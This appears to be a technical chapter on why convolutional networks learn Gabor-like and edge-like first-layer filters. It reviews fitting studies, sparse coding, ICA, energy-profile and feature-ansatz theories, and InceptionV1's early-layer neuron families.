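Papers often call first-layer filters "Gabor-like", usually judging by eye. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) measured the resemblance in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*. They trained a network on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and fitted a Gabor function to each of its 64 first-layer filters, which have 7×7 weights. For the 48 filters that fitted best, the mean correlation between the filter and its Gabor function was 0.926, so the function accounts for about 86% of the variation among the weights. A freely placed Gabor function has about eight parameters, so it describes a filter's 49 weights much more compactly, though not exactly.

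The sample somewhat overstates how well Gabor functions fit the filters. It leaves out the 16 worst fits, and some of the filters had more complicated shapes that were neither Gabor functions nor simple blobs. The network also had an extra layer in front, whose single filter learned to act as a round centre-surround filter. Without that layer, blobs and oriented filters appeared together, as they do in AlexNet. Because the images were greyscale, the network could not learn colour filters.

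Sums of Gabor functions can describe some of the odder shapes. *Analytic Convolutional Layer* (2024) uses three Gabor functions, with 12 parameters in total, to reproduce one pattern from a pretrained network. This is weaker evidence than a good fit with one function, because a sum of enough Gabor functions can match any filter.

A stricter test is to build the layer from Gabor functions and see whether the network still works. Alekseev and Bobe did this with AlexNet and matched its standard accuracy on ImageNet, according to *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2019). Pérez and colleagues replaced up to three early layers in several networks, on smaller benchmarks. Accuracy stayed high, and the networks became harder to fool with small malicious changes to the image. These results indicate that the Gabor shape is sufficient for the first layer. But in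 both cases the parameters of the Gabor functions were set by gradient descent, so people did not have to know which angles and frequencies the network needs.

Pearce, Foong and Brintrup (2020), in *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks*, came closer to specifying those as well. They drew the angle, wavelength and other parameters at random from hand-set ranges and used the resulting filters as starting weights. In networks of one to three layers, this gave small gains in training speed and final accuracy over ordinary random weights. Training could still change the filters, so this method isn't a full rebuild either.

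### Whether the filters detect edges

An edge detector should answer one question: is there an edge here? The output of a linear filter mixes several answers. Take the 3×3 vertical edge filter from earlier, with ones on the left and minus ones on the right, and apply it to these two patches:

```
5  1  1        7  7  1
5  1  1        7  1  1
5  1  1        1  1  1
```

The left patch contains a faint vertical edge and the right one a stronger diagonal edge. In both, the left column adds up to 15 and the right column to 3, so the filter outputs 12. A later layer that receives only this output cannot distinguish a change in angle from a change in contrast.

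Colour causes a similar problem. Suppose a filter has a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right in all three colour channels. On a boundary between pure red and pure green, the red channel contributes +1 and the green channel −1, so the output is 0. If we reverse the signs in the green channel and set the blue weights to zero, the filter gives 2 on that boundary but 0 on a boundary between white and black. Each filter gives 0 on an edge that is obvious to a person with normal colour vision.

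*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) proved that no single linear filter with a threshold can detect edges regardless of colour. A simplified version of the argument uses three patches: one that is white on the left and black on the right, one that is the reverse, and their average, which is a uniform grey. Because the filter is linear, its output on the grey patch is the average of its outputs on the two edges. If both edges score above the threshold, so does the grey patch, even though it has no edge.

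They then trained small models to distinguish 5×5 patches containing a diagonal edge in random colours from patches of random noise. After 1,000 updates, a single linear unit was 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing, while a network with three filters in a hidden layer reached 99.9%. The linear unit's score probably exaggerates its limitations. A unit that accepted only edges much redder on one particular side would beat chance, but every edge is as common as its reverse, so the examples push the weights in opposite directions during training.

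Le and Kayal also tested VGG-16, a deeper classifier that uses 3×3 filters throughout. For each layer and each of eight edge angles, they chose the best neuron and the threshold most favourable to it.

| Layer of VGG-16 | Receptive field | Accuracy of the best neuron, by edge angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 56% |
| 2 | 5×5 | 60–63% |
| 3 | 9×9 | 87–98% |

The first layer is at a disadvantage here because a 3×3 filter covers only part of a 5×5 patch. AlexNet's 11×11 filters might do better. But the second layer covers the whole patch and still does poorly. In VGG-16, neurons that respond to edges fairly independently of colour first appear in layer 3.

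Le and Kayal also built a neuron that meets the stricter definition. It subtracts the mean of each colour channel, applies the same filter shape to all three, and adds up the absolute values, so changes in opposite directions or different colours can't cancel each other out. Using these neurons in the first layer of a smaller VGG network lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 77.5%, but raised its accuracy on colour negatives of the same photographs from 32.7% to 76.3%. The ordinary network evidently used the colour information that a pure edge detector discards.

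"Edge filter" is therefore a better name than "edge detector" for the oriented filters in the first layer, though neither name suits the colour blobs. The oriented filters correspond to the gradient step of Canny's method, which also has to combine the outputs of two filters nonlinearly to measure the strength of an edge at any angle.

### Filter shapes in newer networks

Vision transformers, which became a common alternative to convolutional networks after 2020, start by cutting the image into patches and multiplying each patch by a matrix of learned weights, a step called patch embedding. This step is a convolution whose stride equals its filter size. Because it is linear and acts directly on pixels, its weights can be drawn as pictures, like AlexNet's. Many recent convolutional networks begin the same way, and Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, describe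 the filters in these patch layers as Gabor-like. They don't report what fraction of the filters are Gabor-like, because they excluded these layers from their count and studied the later ones.

Those later layers use depthwise convolution. An ordinary 7×7 neuron reading 96 channels has a separate 7×7 slice for each channel, or 4,704 weights. A depthwise layer has only one 7×7 filter per channel, and a separate step then mixes the channels:

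```
Y[i] = Σ(j)  W[i,j] · (K[j] ∗ X[j])
```

Here K[j] is the filter for channel j, ∗ is convolution, and W[i,j] sets how much of the result goes into output channel i. This separates the spatial pattern from the mixing of channels, so K[j] can be drawn as a small picture at any depth, although what channel j represents remains unknown.

Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million filters of each of two sizes and trained a small network to compress each filter into a single number and reconstruct it. Ten patterns recurred, in deep layers as well as early ones. Several resemble a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, which looks like a bright spot with a dark ring or a dark spot with a bright ring. Others resemble first or second derivatives of that shape, which are oriented like edge and line filters, and some are crosses. Ordinary convolutional layers beyond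 the first showed no such recurring patterns.

This scheme fitted 95% of the filters in ConvNeXt Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, and 97% in its successor, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. It fitted 81% in HorNet, 79% in MogaNet and 57% in ConvMixer, three other recent designs. The criterion was fairly loose, because a filter counted if its cosine similarity to some reconstruction was at least 0.7, and at that limit the two share only about half of their variation. The percentages measure how many filters belong to a recognisable family, but a formula for a Gaussian derivative would fit many of those filters only roughly.

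Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, tested how much the remaining differences matter. They replaced every depthwise filter in trained networks with the closest match from a short list of patterns, allowing each copy its own scale and offset, and did not train the networks further. To choose the list, they started with 50 patterns and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal hurt ConvNeXt V2 Tiny least, then repeated the search around the best remaining patterns and ended up with eight. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

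| Depthwise filters | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 83.0% | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| 50 evenly sampled patterns | 75.4% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| 10 evenly sampled patterns | 1.0% | 2.0% | 70.5% |
| 8 selected patterns | 76.7% | 82.8% | 78.1% |
| 8 random patterns | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Replacing all 49,632 depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Huge with just eight patterns lowers its accuracy by 3.5 points. The same eight also work in HorNet, which was not used to choose them. This replacement is an edit in the sense used earlier, and it is stronger evidence than the clustering because it measures the effect on the network's answers. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) describes the eight with formulas. One is a Gaussian blob, and another sharpens the image. The paper notes that earlier theory had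 derived Gaussian derivatives as the natural filters for the first layer of a vision system, but had given no comparable reason to expect them in higher layers.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) report in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that depthwise filters remain general at every depth, and that frozen filters from a network trained on one dataset work well on another. In the transfer experiments by Yosinski and colleagues, later layers were specialised, but those experiments copied whole layers, including the weights that combine channels, while the newer ones concern only the spatial filters. Both findings can be true if the specialisation is mostly in the mixing weights W. The depthwise filters of ConvNeXt V2 Huge contain about 2.4 million weights, less than 0.4% of the network's 660 million parameters, and most of the rest mix channels.

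## Why training produces similar first-layer filters in different networks

AlexNet's loss doesn't directly reward edge filters, yet networks with other architectures, starting weights and training images learn similar kinds of first-layer filters. Two studies from the 1990s obtained such filters from an explicit objective, without labels or a classifier.

### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. They assumed that a small patch of a natural photograph is the sum of a few patterns from a large stock. If φᵢ is the i-th pattern and aᵢ is the amount of it in a patch I, their loss is

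```
E = Σ(x,y) [ I(x,y) − Σ(i) aᵢ·φᵢ(x,y) ]²  +  β · Σ(i) S(aᵢ/σ)

S(z) = log(1 + z²)
```

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second, with weight β and a fixed scale σ, penalises using many patterns at once. For example, the amounts (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have a sum of squares of 25, but with σ = 1 the penalty is log 26 ≈ 3.3 for the first and log 10 + log 17 ≈ 5.1 for the second. The loss therefore favours one strong pattern over two medium ones.

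During training, the algorithm holds the patterns fixed while it finds the amounts that minimise E for each patch. After every 100 patches, it uses gradient descent to change the patterns slightly and lower E. Olshausen and Field ran this on 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all of the 192 patterns had become small edges or stripes, each with one orientation and one scale. Their average length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2 for the receptive fields of simple cells.

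The φᵢ are patterns combined in varying amounts to make an image, not filters applied to it. But when Olshausen and Field mapped how the amount of each φᵢ responded to single bright spots, the resulting receptive fields looked very similar to the patterns.

The edges came from the photographs, because the loss only rewards using few ingredients. The same algorithm learned single pixels when trained on artificial images made of a few random bright pixels, and gratings when trained on images made of a few gratings that filled the whole patch.

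### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, used statistical independence instead of sparseness as the criterion for learning filters. If x is a patch written as a list of pixel values and each row of a matrix W is a filter, the filters' outputs are u = Wx. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a W that makes these outputs independent, so that knowing one of them gives no information about the others. Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. For example, if z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, z and z² are uncorrelated even though z determines z².

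Their algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and repeatedly updates the filters by

```
ΔW ∝ ( Id + (1 − 2y)·uᵀ ) · W
```

where Id is the identity matrix. The updates average out to zero once the squashed version of each output is uncorrelated with every other output. Squashing is nonlinear, so this condition involves more than the ordinary correlations between outputs.

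Bell and Sejnowski applied the rule to 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four photographs of subjects such as trees and leaves. Most of the 144 resulting filters were localised and oriented, and some looked like Gabor functions. The ICA filters match AlexNet's imperfectly because they were mostly of high spatial frequency.

They also showed why zero correlation would not have been enough. If C is the covariance matrix of the patches, the outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance whenever

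```
WᵀW = C⁻¹
```

Many matrices satisfy this equation. If W does, so does RW for any rotation R, because (RW)ᵀRW = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. One solution comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which patches vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Its filters are waves that extend across the whole patch. Another solution has filters with a single bright pixel and a dark surround. The ICA filters are between these two in how far they extend across the patch.

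ICA also gave the sparsest outputs, as measured by kurtosis. For a quantity with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve and high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. For example, it is 7 for a number that is 0 nine times in ten and otherwise ±1. Bell and Sejnowski measured a mean kurtosis of 10.04 for the ICA filters, 3.74 for the PCA filters and 4.5 for the single-pixel filters.

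Correlations between pixels depend on how much of each spatial frequency an image contains, but not on how the waves at those frequencies line up. Edges form where waves of many frequencies line up, so these correlations don't capture them. Olshausen and Field illustrate this with images whose waves have been shifted at random. The shifting removes the edges, but the principal components look identical to those of the original images.

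### The energy profile of a first layer

A classifier's loss rewards neither sparseness nor independence. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) tested whether edge filters appear because they help the network recognise objects. Their results, which cover one measurable property of the first layer, are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The property is how strongly the layer as a whole responds to each spatial frequency. Chowers and Weiss take the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the training patches as a set of standard patterns. In natural photographs, each component is close to a wave of one frequency, and patches vary most along the low-frequency ones. For a layer with K filters w₁ to w_K, the energy profile is the list of numbers eᵢ given by

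```
eᵢ² = (1/K) · Σ(k) (wₖ · uᵢ)²
```

For a patch of two pixels, the components are average brightness, (1, 1)/√2, and contrast, (1, −1)/√2. A layer with the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) has e₁² = (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and e₂² = (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so its profile is flat.

Random starting weights also have a roughly flat profile. After training, the profile is high at intermediate frequencies and low at both ends. The table gives the correlation between pairs of profiles for VGG11 (a shallower relative of VGG-16) and ResNet18 (which has shortcuts around its layers). CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and CelebA is a set of photographs of faces.

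| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 from different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 with different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 with true labels and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 after and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

These networks have 3×3 filters over three colours, so a profile has only 27 numbers, and two profiles with smooth humps in similar places will correlate strongly. Even so, the last row shows that training changes the profile.

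### Random labels and frozen filters

The fourth row of the table comes from networks trained on photographs with random labels. Such a network can only memorise its training set, because the labels have no connection with what the photographs show. No set of filters should be especially good for recognising random categories, yet these networks learned nearly the same profile as networks trained with true labels.

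In another experiment, Chowers and Weiss left the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the layers after it. In deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10, this made almost no difference to loss or accuracy on training or validation images. The later layers evidently compensated for the random filters. The difference was larger in shallower networks.

The result of the second experiment may not hold for AlexNet. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 values, so a first layer with 64 random filters loses little information that later layers could need. AlexNet has only 96 filters for patches of 363 values, so random filters would discard most of the patch's dimensions, and the choice of filters probably matters more.

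For networks with small filters, though, the two experiments together are good evidence that usefulness for recognition doesn't explain the shared profile. If many first layers lead to equally good classifiers, training must keep producing one of them because of the images or gradient descent.

### A formula from a linear network

Chowers and Weiss derived the profile for a network simple enough to solve. It has one layer of K filters and no ReLU, and its output is the sum of all the filters' outputs, averaged over positions. If w̄ is the average filter and p̄ is the average patch of an image, the output is

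```
ŷ = K · (w̄ · p̄)
```

With a squared-error loss, the gradient is the same for every filter, so all of them change by the same amount at each step. We can follow the average filter along one principal component at a time. Let cᵢ be its weight along component i, λᵢ the spread of the patches along that component (λ was the wavelength in the Gabor formula), and bᵢ the strength of the association between the component and the labels. Leaving out constants, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

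```
cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(t−1) + η·( bᵢ − λᵢ²·cᵢ(t−1) )
```

Starting from zero, the weights after one and two steps are ηbᵢ and ηbᵢ·(1 + (1 − ηλᵢ²)). Each further step adds another power of (1 − ηλᵢ²), and the sum of this geometric series is

```
cᵢ(t) = bᵢ · ( 1 − (1 − η·λᵢ²)^t ) / λᵢ²
```

Next comes an assumption about the labels. If they have no real association with component i, then bᵢ is just a chance correlation in a finite training set. Its typical size is proportional to λᵢ, because patches that vary more along a component produce larger accidental correlations. Putting λᵢ in place of bᵢ gives, up to a constant,

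```
eᵢ = ( 1 − (1 − η·λᵢ²)^t ) / λᵢ
```

The labels have dropped out of the formula, which is why true and random labels should give the same profile. Here are its values for η = 0.1:

| Spread λ of the patches | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 1000 | t → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low frequency) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (intermediate) | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 (high frequency) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 10 |

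After one step, the layer is most sensitive to low frequencies. After ten steps, its sensitivity peaks at an intermediate frequency, as in the trained networks. After a thousand, it is most sensitive to high frequencies. Gradient descent finishes fitting the components that vary most first, and training of a real network stops long before it has finished fitting the others.

The spread of the layer's output along a component is λᵢ·eᵢ. In the limit, eᵢ = 1/λᵢ, so the spread is 1 for every component. Engineers call this whitening, because white noise also has equal amounts of every frequency. Whitening removes the correlation between outputs at different positions. In the table, the output spreads at t = 10 are 0.99, 0.65 and 0.01, so the layer has whitened the low frequency almost completely and the high one hardly at all.

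### Tests of the formula on real networks

Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with the profiles of ordinary nonlinear networks. The correlation was 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA, and 0.90 on average for five models trained on ImageNet. With random starting weights, it was about 0.1. For each network, they chose the value of t, the formula's one adjustable number, that gave the best match.

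The formula also implies that trained first layers should partly whiten their input. The correlation between pixels ten apart is above 0.5 in raw photographs, and it is almost the same between outputs of random filters. It is about 0.2 between outputs of trained filters, while complete whitening would make it zero.

Two edits to the training data are better evidence because they come with predictions about what should change. In the first, Chowers and Weiss made the labels depend on component 15 by sorting the CIFAR-10 images by how much of it they contained and splitting them into ten equal classes. This broke the assumption behind the formula, and the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels dropped to about zero. In the second, they amplified one component in every patch and left the labels alone. The profile changed as the formula predicts for the new λ.

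The assumption looks reasonable for ordinary labels. How much of one spatial frequency a photograph's patches contain has little to do with whether it shows a dog, for example. The measured correlations between components and categories were close to zero for every category in CIFAR-10 and in a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

It is a little odd that the formula works so well, because the linear network learns only from accidental correlations, whereas a real classifier also learns real differences between dogs and cats. A likely reason is that the gradient for a first-layer filter is always a weighted sum of patches, whatever the later layers are doing. If the weights are unrelated to a particular component, the gradient along that component will be roughly proportional to the patches' spread along it.

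### What the energy profile cannot explain

Rotating the earlier two-pixel filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) into each other by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, which gives (√2, 0) and (0, √2). The original layer has a brightness filter and a contrast filter, while the rotated layer only copies single pixels, but both have the profile (1, 1).

Chowers and Weiss note that any such rotation of the filters leaves the profile unchanged, so even a perfect prediction of the profile would not explain why each filter is localised and oriented. Bell and Sejnowski found the same rotational freedom in WᵀW = C⁻¹. The linear network can't even explain why the filters differ from one another, because all of them receive the same update.

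### The argument from the mathematics of convolution

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, attribute the shape of individual filters to convolution itself, independently of the training images. Sliding any filter over an endless wave produces a wave of the same frequency, with a different strength and perhaps a shift. For example, the 3×3 vertical edge filter turns stripes with a wavelength of four pixels into an output with the same wavelength. Mathematicians therefore call waves the eigenfunctions of convolution.

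A wave extends over the whole image, but a network also needs information about where things are. Multiplying the wave by a window that fades towards its edges makes the wave local. If the window is bell-shaped, the result is a Gabor function. Hadji and Wildes argue that these windowed waves are the natural filters for a convolutional layer because a bank of them can represent any input piece by piece.

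Their argument applies to every convolutional layer, so it predicts Gabor-like filters throughout a network. They tested this by fitting Gabor functions to all the filters in AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet, the median root-mean-square error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in later layers. For comparison, adding about 6% random noise to a perfect Gabor function gives an error of 0.04.

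The fits are less impressive than they look because most of the filters in these networks are 3×3 or smaller, and a function with several adjustable parameters can closely match many arrangements of nine weights. The natural control would be to fit untrained filters of the same size and strength. Babaiee and colleagues looked for recurring shapes across many networks and found none in ordinary convolutional layers beyond the first.

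The argument also does not explain why training favours some filters over others. Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with any filter, including a random one, so the preference must come from something in the training, but the argument includes neither a loss nor an update rule. Oriented filters do not require convolution either, since sparse coding and ICA produce them from separate patches. And when Chowers and Weiss amplified one component of the images, the learned profile changed, which should not happen if the filters are independent of the input.

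One result, from Ralph Linsker in 1986, does support Hadji and Wildes. He obtained oriented filters from a layered network that received only random noise. Natural photographs are therefore not the only possible source of such filters, though they are the likely source in an image classifier.

### The average gradient outer product

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a different account in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). They suggest that a layer comes to amplify those directions of its input to which the network's output is most sensitive. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output f would change if each input value rose a little. Its outer product with itself is a table with an entry for every pair of input values. Averaged over the training examples, this gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.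 The "neural feature ansatz" is the conjecture that, for a trained layer with weights W and some positive power s,

```
WᵀW  ∝  ( (1/n) · Σ(x) ∇f(x)·∇f(x)ᵀ )^s
```

Suppose a network computes |x₁ − x₂|, the contrast between two pixels, by adding the outputs of two ReLU neurons with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The gradient is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the outer product is the same for both:

```
AGOP =   1  −1          WᵀW =   2  −2
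        −1   1                 −2   2
```

The two matrices are proportional, as the ansatz requires.

In fully connected networks, where every neuron reads the whole input, the correlation between the two sides was above 0.97 for the first layer on a variety of tasks. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, adapted the ansatz to convolution by taking gradients with respect to patches:

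```
WᵀW  ∝  Σ(images) Σ(patches p)  ∇ₚf · ∇ₚfᵀ
```

They tested it on networks pretrained on ImageNet. In AlexNet and VGG13, the Pearson correlation between the two sides was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer. The correlations were lower before training.

The matrix WᵀW contains more information than the energy profile. It determines the profile (eᵢ² = uᵢᵀWᵀWuᵢ/K), and for 3×3 colour filters it has 378 distinct entries, while the profile has 27. But WᵀW does not identify the individual filters, because a rotation of the filters leaves it unchanged too.

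The relation is also partly circular. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a patch is Wᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the filters' outputs. The right-hand side is therefore Wᵀ(Σ g·gᵀ)W, so W appears on both sides. The relation describes a balance in the finished network, and it isn't enough to calculate the filters from the photographs alone.

Beaglehole and colleagues partly answered this by obtaining edge filters without a neural network. They start with a kernel machine, a convex method that classifies an image by its similarity to the training images. They compute the classifier's average gradient outer product (AGOP) over image patches and use this matrix to redefine similarity, so that differences along directions that strongly affect the classifier's output count for more. Then they fit the classifier again and repeat. When they trained on photographs of house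 numbers, the main directions (eigenvectors) of the final matrix resembled edge filters, and the matrix also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs.

The learned matrix raised accuracy on house numbers from 81.4% to 85.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 68.0%, although edge-like directions appeared there too. Like the frozen-filter experiment, this suggests that a system can learn edge filters without benefiting much from them.

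They also proved that the relation holds exactly after one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under certain conditions on the later layers. But after that step, every filter is a multiple of a single pattern, so the theorem doesn't cover the later training in which filters develop different patterns.

### Objections to the ansatz

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when the relation is exact. In a network of L linear layers, it holds throughout training with the power s = 1/L, if the layers start in balance with one another. The right power therefore depends on depth, whereas the convolutional version uses a power of 1 for every layer. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the relation also holds eventually from other starting points. In one of their examples with five linear layers, the two sides already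 had a cosine similarity of 0.915 before training, so scores around 0.9 are not always strong evidence.

They also found a simple nonlinear network for which the relation fails. The function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) needs just two ReLU neurons, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, the two matrices are

```
WᵀW =  1  0          AGOP =  0.50  0.25
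       0  1                  0.25  0.50
```

The AGOP's off-diagonal entries are 0.25 because both inputs are positive a quarter of the time, and no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW. Yet the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices is exactly 1, because adding a constant to all the entries of a matrix doesn't change the correlation. A high Pearson correlation, such as those from the ImageNet networks, does not show that two matrices are proportional. Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the two matrices exactly proportional without changing the network's output.

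Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a replacement. Training with weight decay of strength μ stops changing W when the pull of the loss and the pull of the decay cancel out. Setting the total gradient to zero and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

```
WᵀW = −(1/(n·μ)) · Σ(x) ∇ℓ(x) · h(x)ᵀ
```

where h(x) is the layer's input for example x and ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to this input. The equation has no adjustable power, and it must hold wherever training has fully converged. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, it generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did.

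Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a task to distinguish between the two accounts. It has four inputs and the target 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the input is almost always (1, 1, 0, 0). The AGOP is an average over the data, so x₁ and x₂ dominate it. The weights are mostly on x₃ and x₄, whose product has a coefficient 50 times as large. In the trained network, WᵀW had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with the AGOP and 0.994 with the new formula. The example shows that the ansatz is not a general law, but it is weak evidence about image classifiers because photographs are very different from this data.

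Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that the replacement correlates poorly with the weights for most of training, and that the correlation rises sharply near the end. The replacement is a condition on the finished network, so it describes little of how the filters form.

### What could fix the individual filters

None of these formulas for WᵀW can distinguish edge filters from rotated mixtures of them, but the ReLU can, because it acts on each filter's output separately. Rotating the filters before the ReLU therefore generally changes what the network computes. The S-shaped curve in Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm has a similar role, and that algorithm produces localised, oriented filters.

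*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) proposes ICA as a simplified model of how a first layer learns. It cites the resemblance between ICA filters and AlexNet's, and how the kurtosis of first-layer outputs changed in three deep networks during training on ImageNet. This is probably the best available guess about why individual filters have the shapes they do, although resemblance is weak evidence for a shared cause. A stronger test would be to train classifiers on photographs whose component sine waves have been randomly shifted, which removes the edges but keeps the correlations between pixels. If ICA is the right model, the energy profile should remain and the localised edge filters should disappear.

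## How InceptionV1 combines edges into textures and object boundaries

In 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI published a survey of all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google designed in 2014. These layers contain about a tenth of the network's neurons. The team studied what each neuron responds to and sorted the neurons into families that respond to similar things, often at different angles or in different colours.

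| Layer | Neurons | What the main families respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | edges, stripes and colour contrasts |
| 2 | 64 | edges and colour contrasts, with more tolerance for position |
| 3 | 192 | lines, corners, tiny curves and simple textures |
| 4 | 256 | curves, small circles, absence of colour and changes in texture |
| 5 | 480 | object boundaries, complex curves, fur, eyes and very small heads |

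### How the team sorted the neurons

The team used four kinds of evidence. The first was feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise one neuron's output. This is gradient ascent on the image instead of gradient descent on the weights. A single image can mislead if the neuron responds to several patterns, so researchers also optimise a batch of images at once. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena et al., 2018) looks for images that all excite the neuron strongly but are as different from one another as possible. For an edge detector that tolerates shifts, such a batch should contain edges in several positions.

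The second kind of evidence was photographs that excite the neuron. The other two were its incoming weights, which show how the network builds the feature, and its outgoing weights, which show where the network uses it.

Any one of these can give the wrong label. An automatic labelling method matched neuron 372 in the fifth layer with cats, but the team think it detects whiskers pointing left. They wrote whole articles about a few families of neurons but spent only a few minutes on many other neurons, so a label in the survey is often just a first hypothesis.

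### An edge detector that tolerates shifts

According to *Distill*, Dynamically Typed's newsletter summary of the survey, 85% of the first-layer filters detect either lines or colour contrast. The line detectors are roughly Gabor filters. They almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, and the second layer uses these pairs.

Take this filter, F, which has a bright bar in the middle, and its negative, −F:

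```
−1  2  −1
−1  2  −1
−1  2  −1
```

The table shows what the two neurons output, with no bias, for patches whose three rows are all the same.

| Each row of the patch | F after ReLU | −F after ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 9 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 9 9 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 9 9 1 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 9 1 1 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 9 9 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two patches contain the same edge, shifted by one pixel. F responds to only one of them, and −F responds to the other. The sum of their outputs also stays the same when the dark and bright sides are swapped. It still depends on orientation, because in a patch with a horizontal edge every row is uniform and both filters output 0.

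A second-layer neuron can compute this sum directly. The filters in that layer are 1×1, so each neuron has a single weight for each first-layer channel. With a weight of 1 on both channels, it computes

```
max(0, Z) + max(0, −Z) = |Z|
```

where Z is the output of F before the ReLU. Le and Kayal used absolute values for the same purpose in their hand-built edge neuron.

One pair of filters can't respond steadily to every pattern. As fine stripes slide past, Z varies like a cosine, so |Z| drops to zero twice per wavelength. If we add a second pair, shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, the total is |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which stays between 1 and 1.41. The real second-layer neurons combine several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including opposite pairs. Olah's team call them "complex Gabor" detectors, after the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats.

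### Lines, circles and the absence of colour

The third layer has 3×3 filters, so its neurons can respond to arrangements of second-layer features. About a quarter of these neurons detect lines. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows that a change of colour across a line excites these detectors and a change of colour along the line inhibits them, whatever the hues.

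Some shapes depend only on how the edges are arranged around a centre. If the weights favour edges at right angles to the radius, the neuron detects a small circle. If they favour edges along the radius, it detects lines spreading out from a point.

The fourth layer has neurons that respond to the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights of a black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour features. In simplified form, with three colour features c₁, c₂ and c₃ and a bias of 10, its output is

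```
Y = max(0, 10 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)
```

On a grey patch, all three features are 0 and the output is 10. A strong red that sets c₁ to 12 reduces the output to 0. Olah's team summarise the computation as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). The output falls more gradually than this logical expression implies, because two faint colours with strengths of 4 and 3 still leave an output of 3.

Other neurons in the fourth layer detect colour on one side and black and white on the other. Each of the later layers in InceptionV1 consists of four parallel branches. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that all nine of these detectors are in one branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be less than one in 100 million.

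### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen neurons in the fourth layer detect a change from fine texture on one side to smooth texture on the other, a feature that a person would be less likely to think of in advance than curves or circles. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes how these neurons work.

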